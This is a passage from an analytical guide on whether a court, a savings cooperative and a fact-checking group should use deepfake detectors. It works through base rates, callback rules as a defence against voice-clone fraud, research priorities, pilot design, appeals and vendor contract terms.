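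The best alternative is to order the original device and the phone company's records. Each order takes a clerk about two hours, so the year's 30 disputes use all 60 hours. If this evidence settles four disputes in five, six remain. The judge would accept the recordings in those six because nine in ten are genuine, and the court would make about 0.6 wrong decisions a year. Investigators used similar powers when they issued subpoenas over the Biden robocall.

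A detector doesn't improve on this. With a 10% base rate and these error rates, a flagged recording is as likely to be fake as genuine. Rejecting the flagged recordings in the six unsettled disputes would therefore produce as many errors as accepting them, however few disputes the records settle.

The other options are worse. If the court ordered records only after a flag, it would save about 55 clerk hours but accept 1.65 fakes a year without further checks and make more wrong decisions, about 1.9. If it rejected every flagged recording and accepted the rest, it would make three wrong decisions a year, the same as if it accepted every recording without checking.

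So the court does best without a detector of its own, though either of two changes would reverse this. If the tool still caught 90% of fakes from forgers who had practised on it, adding its result to the records would prevent about one wrong decision every four years, which might not justify the fees of an expert to explain it. If half of the disputed recordings were fakes, even the weaker detector would prevent more than one wrong decision a year.

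The 10% figure is also an average. Suppose the evidence in one case already makes a fake 30% likely, perhaps because the alleged speaker was in surgery during the call. A flag would then raise the probability to about 79%. A judge can give such a result that weight if a party presents it and it meets the rules of evidence described earlier.

Signed records won't replace these orders soon. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera or recorder cannot establish provenance with high confidence unless its hardware protects the signing process, so a judge shouldn't treat a signature from a party's own device as conclusive.

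### The savings cooperative

A lender cares more about whether money goes to a thief than about whether a voice is synthetic. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) therefore proposes measuring how many attacks a defence stops before the victim acts and how many genuine requests it leaves alone. Its table presents a hypothetical case with 100,000 interactions and a defence that stops 90% of attacks.

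| Share of interactions that are attacks | Genuine requests left alone | Attacks stopped | Genuine requests interrupted | Interruptions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 900 of 1,000 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90 of 100 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90 of 100 | 100 | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 9 of 10 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

In the second row, the defence interrupts about 11 genuine requests for every attack it stops. Whether this is acceptable depends on what an interruption involves. Ho and colleagues argue that more false alarms can be justified when the response is a callback before a large transfer than when it is blocking routine calls, because a callback causes little disruption.

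Suppose the cooperative's year matches that row and each callback costs $10 in staff time and inconvenience to the member. The 1,089 callbacks would cost about $11,000 and take 109 hours. If the cooperative instead refused every flagged request, and each refusal cost a genuine member $400, the 999 false alarms would cost members about $400,000.

The cooperative could also skip the detector and call back on every request that exceeds a set amount or names a new recipient. Suppose 5,000 requests qualify, including 80 of the 100 attacks, and that the average loss is $8,000 for those 80 and $500 for the other 20. The callbacks cost $50,000 and take 500 hours, or about two hours each working day. If they stop 95% of the large attacks, the remaining losses are $42,000, which brings the total cost to $92,000. Without callbacks or a detector, the cooperative would lose $650,000.

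On these figures, using the detector for triage is about $16,000 a year cheaper than the rule, not counting the detector's subscription. It remains cheaper only if it stops at least 87.5% of attacks. The speech detector described earlier, which wrongly flagged 26.9% of authentic recordings, would trigger about 27,000 callbacks a year, costing about $270,000.

Few voice detectors are likely to meet that standard for long. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested defences against voices cloned with open-source software from a few minutes of Mandarin speech. Detectors generalised poorly to unfamiliar cloning methods, and systems that recognise a customer's voice gave only partial protection. The callback rule is therefore the safer choice for most cooperatives, although a larger one might reasonably choose a detector. If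 20,000 requests qualified for a callback, the rule would cost $242,000, and a detector that stopped about 65% of attacks would be cheaper.

Telling the caller the detector's result is no better than using it for triage, since the callback establishes whether the caller is genuine either way, and disclosing the result would show an impostor which voices trigger a flag. Ho and colleagues also think that easy verification helps staff more during a call than a confidence score does.

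The evidence for callbacks consists of cases and reasoning, and the 95% figure is an assumption. An attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive failed when the recipient asked a question the impostor couldn't answer. In Japan in 2026, a suspected deepfake job applicant withdrew when the employer required in-person attendance. By contrast, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent $25 million in 2024 after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic, as Raza recounts.

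*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) advises staff to call back on a number already on file, never one the caller supplies, because an impostor would supply a number they control. For payments above a set amount, it recommends approval from two people who each verify the request separately, since deceiving both is much harder.

Callbacks also work against fraud that involves no deepfake. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, in which someone impersonates a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment, with losses of $3.05 billion. Only 135 of these complaints, with losses of $30 million, mentioned AI. Some victims won't have recognised a cloned voice, but many of the requests came by email, so a voice detector would have had nothing to examine.

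Acting quickly matters when a fraudulent payment goes through. The FBI asked banks to freeze $1.16 billion across 3,900 reported frauds in 2025, and they froze 58% of it. If the cooperative recovered the same share of its losses, each missed attack would cost it less, and a detector would need to stop only about 79% of attacks to beat the callback rule.

### Whether researchers built detectors for the wrong threat

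Raza argues that deepfake researchers prepared for a political catastrophe that never happened. She classified 438 papers on detection from 2017 to 2025, of which 389 addressed a specific threat. Of these, 276 (71%) dealt with video of public figures and 111 with audio, almost always prerecorded. One paper concerned sexual images of private people, one concerned fakes spread through private messages, and none concerned live calls. The count leaves out much work from security conferences, so it may understate research on those threats.

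Raza finds no documented case in which a deepfake video decided a national election in 2024, and people rather than software identified most of the political fakes. She considers the objection that detectors may have deterred forgers, but finds no record of fakes that detection suppressed. She accepts that a later election could be different. Her argument is about where the next research money should go, and she doesn't call for an end to work on political deepfakes.

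The FBI's figures support part of this argument. Complaints that mentioned AI involved losses of $893 million in 2025, so fraud is a large harm. But scams in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in distress accounted for just over $5 million of this, and business email compromise involving AI for $30 million, together about 4% of the total. Raza nevertheless describes voice-clone calls as the fastest-growing deepfake harm by reported losses.

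Investment scams made up 71% of the losses. According to the FBI, these scams use AI to write messages and to create videos and voices of celebrities and company heads. The fake videos and voices are close to the public-figure threat that researchers did prepare for. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* notes that the 2025 report was the first to isolate losses linked to AI, so the figures can't test Raza's claim about growth.

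The evidence on sexual images is stronger. Raza cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea in 2024, sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 schools, and most identified suspects were minors.

These victims usually know that the image is fake. They mainly need platforms to remove it and someone to stop the person spreading it, and a better detector would do neither. Services such as StopNCII.org help platforms recognise copies through a fingerprint, a short code computed from the image, which works equally well for genuine and synthetic pictures. An institution that demanded proof of AI first would delay its help, and might refuse it if the detector missed the fake. Jia and colleagues point out that misuse of someone's likeness can do harm even when it fools nobody. Uploading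 the image to an outside detector also creates another copy of it.

Proof matters if a school or employer believes an intimate image is real and is about to punish the person it appears to show. Even then, the institution could decline to punish someone over an image that another person circulated.

The fact-checking group is best placed to benefit from existing detectors because researchers have studied political clips most. The cooperative's live phone calls are among the least studied.

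### Running a pilot

An institution that still wants a detector can test it alongside its normal work for several months. One person submits the files and stores the results where the staff who make decisions can't see them. Those staff keep tracing clips or calling members back, and the institution later logs each result with what they found. Members and complainants should still know that a tool is analysing their recordings. A court can't secretly send parties' evidence to a vendor, so it could test the detector only on recordings from closed cases, with permission.

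The fact-checking group's pilot is biased because tracing settles the easier clips, while the group would use the detector on the harder ones. To test the detector in conditions closer to actual use, staff can record their judgment after one hour of tracing and their final finding after three. The group can then count how often the early judgment and the detector together would have led to a correct verdict, and how often to a wrong one.

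The cooperative should keep its callback rule and count the attacks that the detector flagged but the rule missed. Ho and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison because some attacks fail without any defence. The cooperative should also record whether each flag came before the money left.

In three months, the cooperative would receive about 25,000 requests, enough to measure the false-positive rate closely, but only about 25 of them would be attacks. If the detector flagged 22 of the attacks, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from 69% to 97%, so the cooperative couldn't tell whether the rate reaches 87.5%. If it flagged 15, the interval would end at 79%, and the cooperative could reject the detector. Some attacks come to light only when a member complains, so staff should wait a couple of months before calculating these rates.

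The institution should write down its measures, the length of the pilot and the stopping rule before it starts, because people who see results as they come in are tempted to stop when they like them. The fact-checking group could decide to end the pilot early if the detector flags five or more of the first 30 authentic clips, which the group would need about five months to collect. The detector would flag that many less than 2% of the time if its false-positive rate were 5%, and about 90% of the time if it were 25%. A leak of private recordings should end the pilot immediately.

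### Appeals and corrections

Before the detector's results affect anyone, the institution should publish who may challenge them, including the person who sent the recording, anyone it appears to show and anyone who loses money or a right because of the result. Jia and colleagues say that stronger sanctions require evidence that others can reproduce and a way for the other party to respond.

A person who didn't run the detector should decide the appeal within a fixed period, perhaps five working days, or one day in the week before a vote. The appellant should receive the verdict, the score and the test counts, and may supply the original file or a witness. The reviewer should rely on evidence other than the detector's output, because running the same tool again would probably repeat any mistake.

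If the flag was wrong, the institution should correct it as it would a wrong published verdict and reverse any action it took, such as freezing a payment. It should also add the recording to its test set if the owner agrees. At the cooperative, the callback already serves as an immediate appeal, and a member who misses the call should be able to confirm the request at a branch.

### Contract terms

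A small buyer should ask for these terms in writing:

- The vendor states the generators, recording conditions, threshold and base rate behind any accuracy figure, as Ho and colleagues recommend.
- The vendor gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model or threshold, and names the version on every result. The old version stays available during that time so that the buyer can test both.
- The price covers enough checks for a full test on the buyer's own material, about 400 files, and for monthly repeats. The buyer may publish what it finds.
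- The tool returns a score, or at least several broad bands, and reports when it cannot process a file.
- The vendor does not train on uploaded files or share them. It deletes them by a fixed date, names the country where it stores them and reports any breach promptly.
- The buyer can export its results at any time, and can leave without a penalty if the false-positive rate on its own material exceeds an agreed limit.
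- The vendor will explain in writing how it produced a result if a court or an appellant asks.

A small newsroom or cooperative has little bargaining power and may get only standard terms, though several institutions could negotiate together. The terms on testing and data handling matter most.
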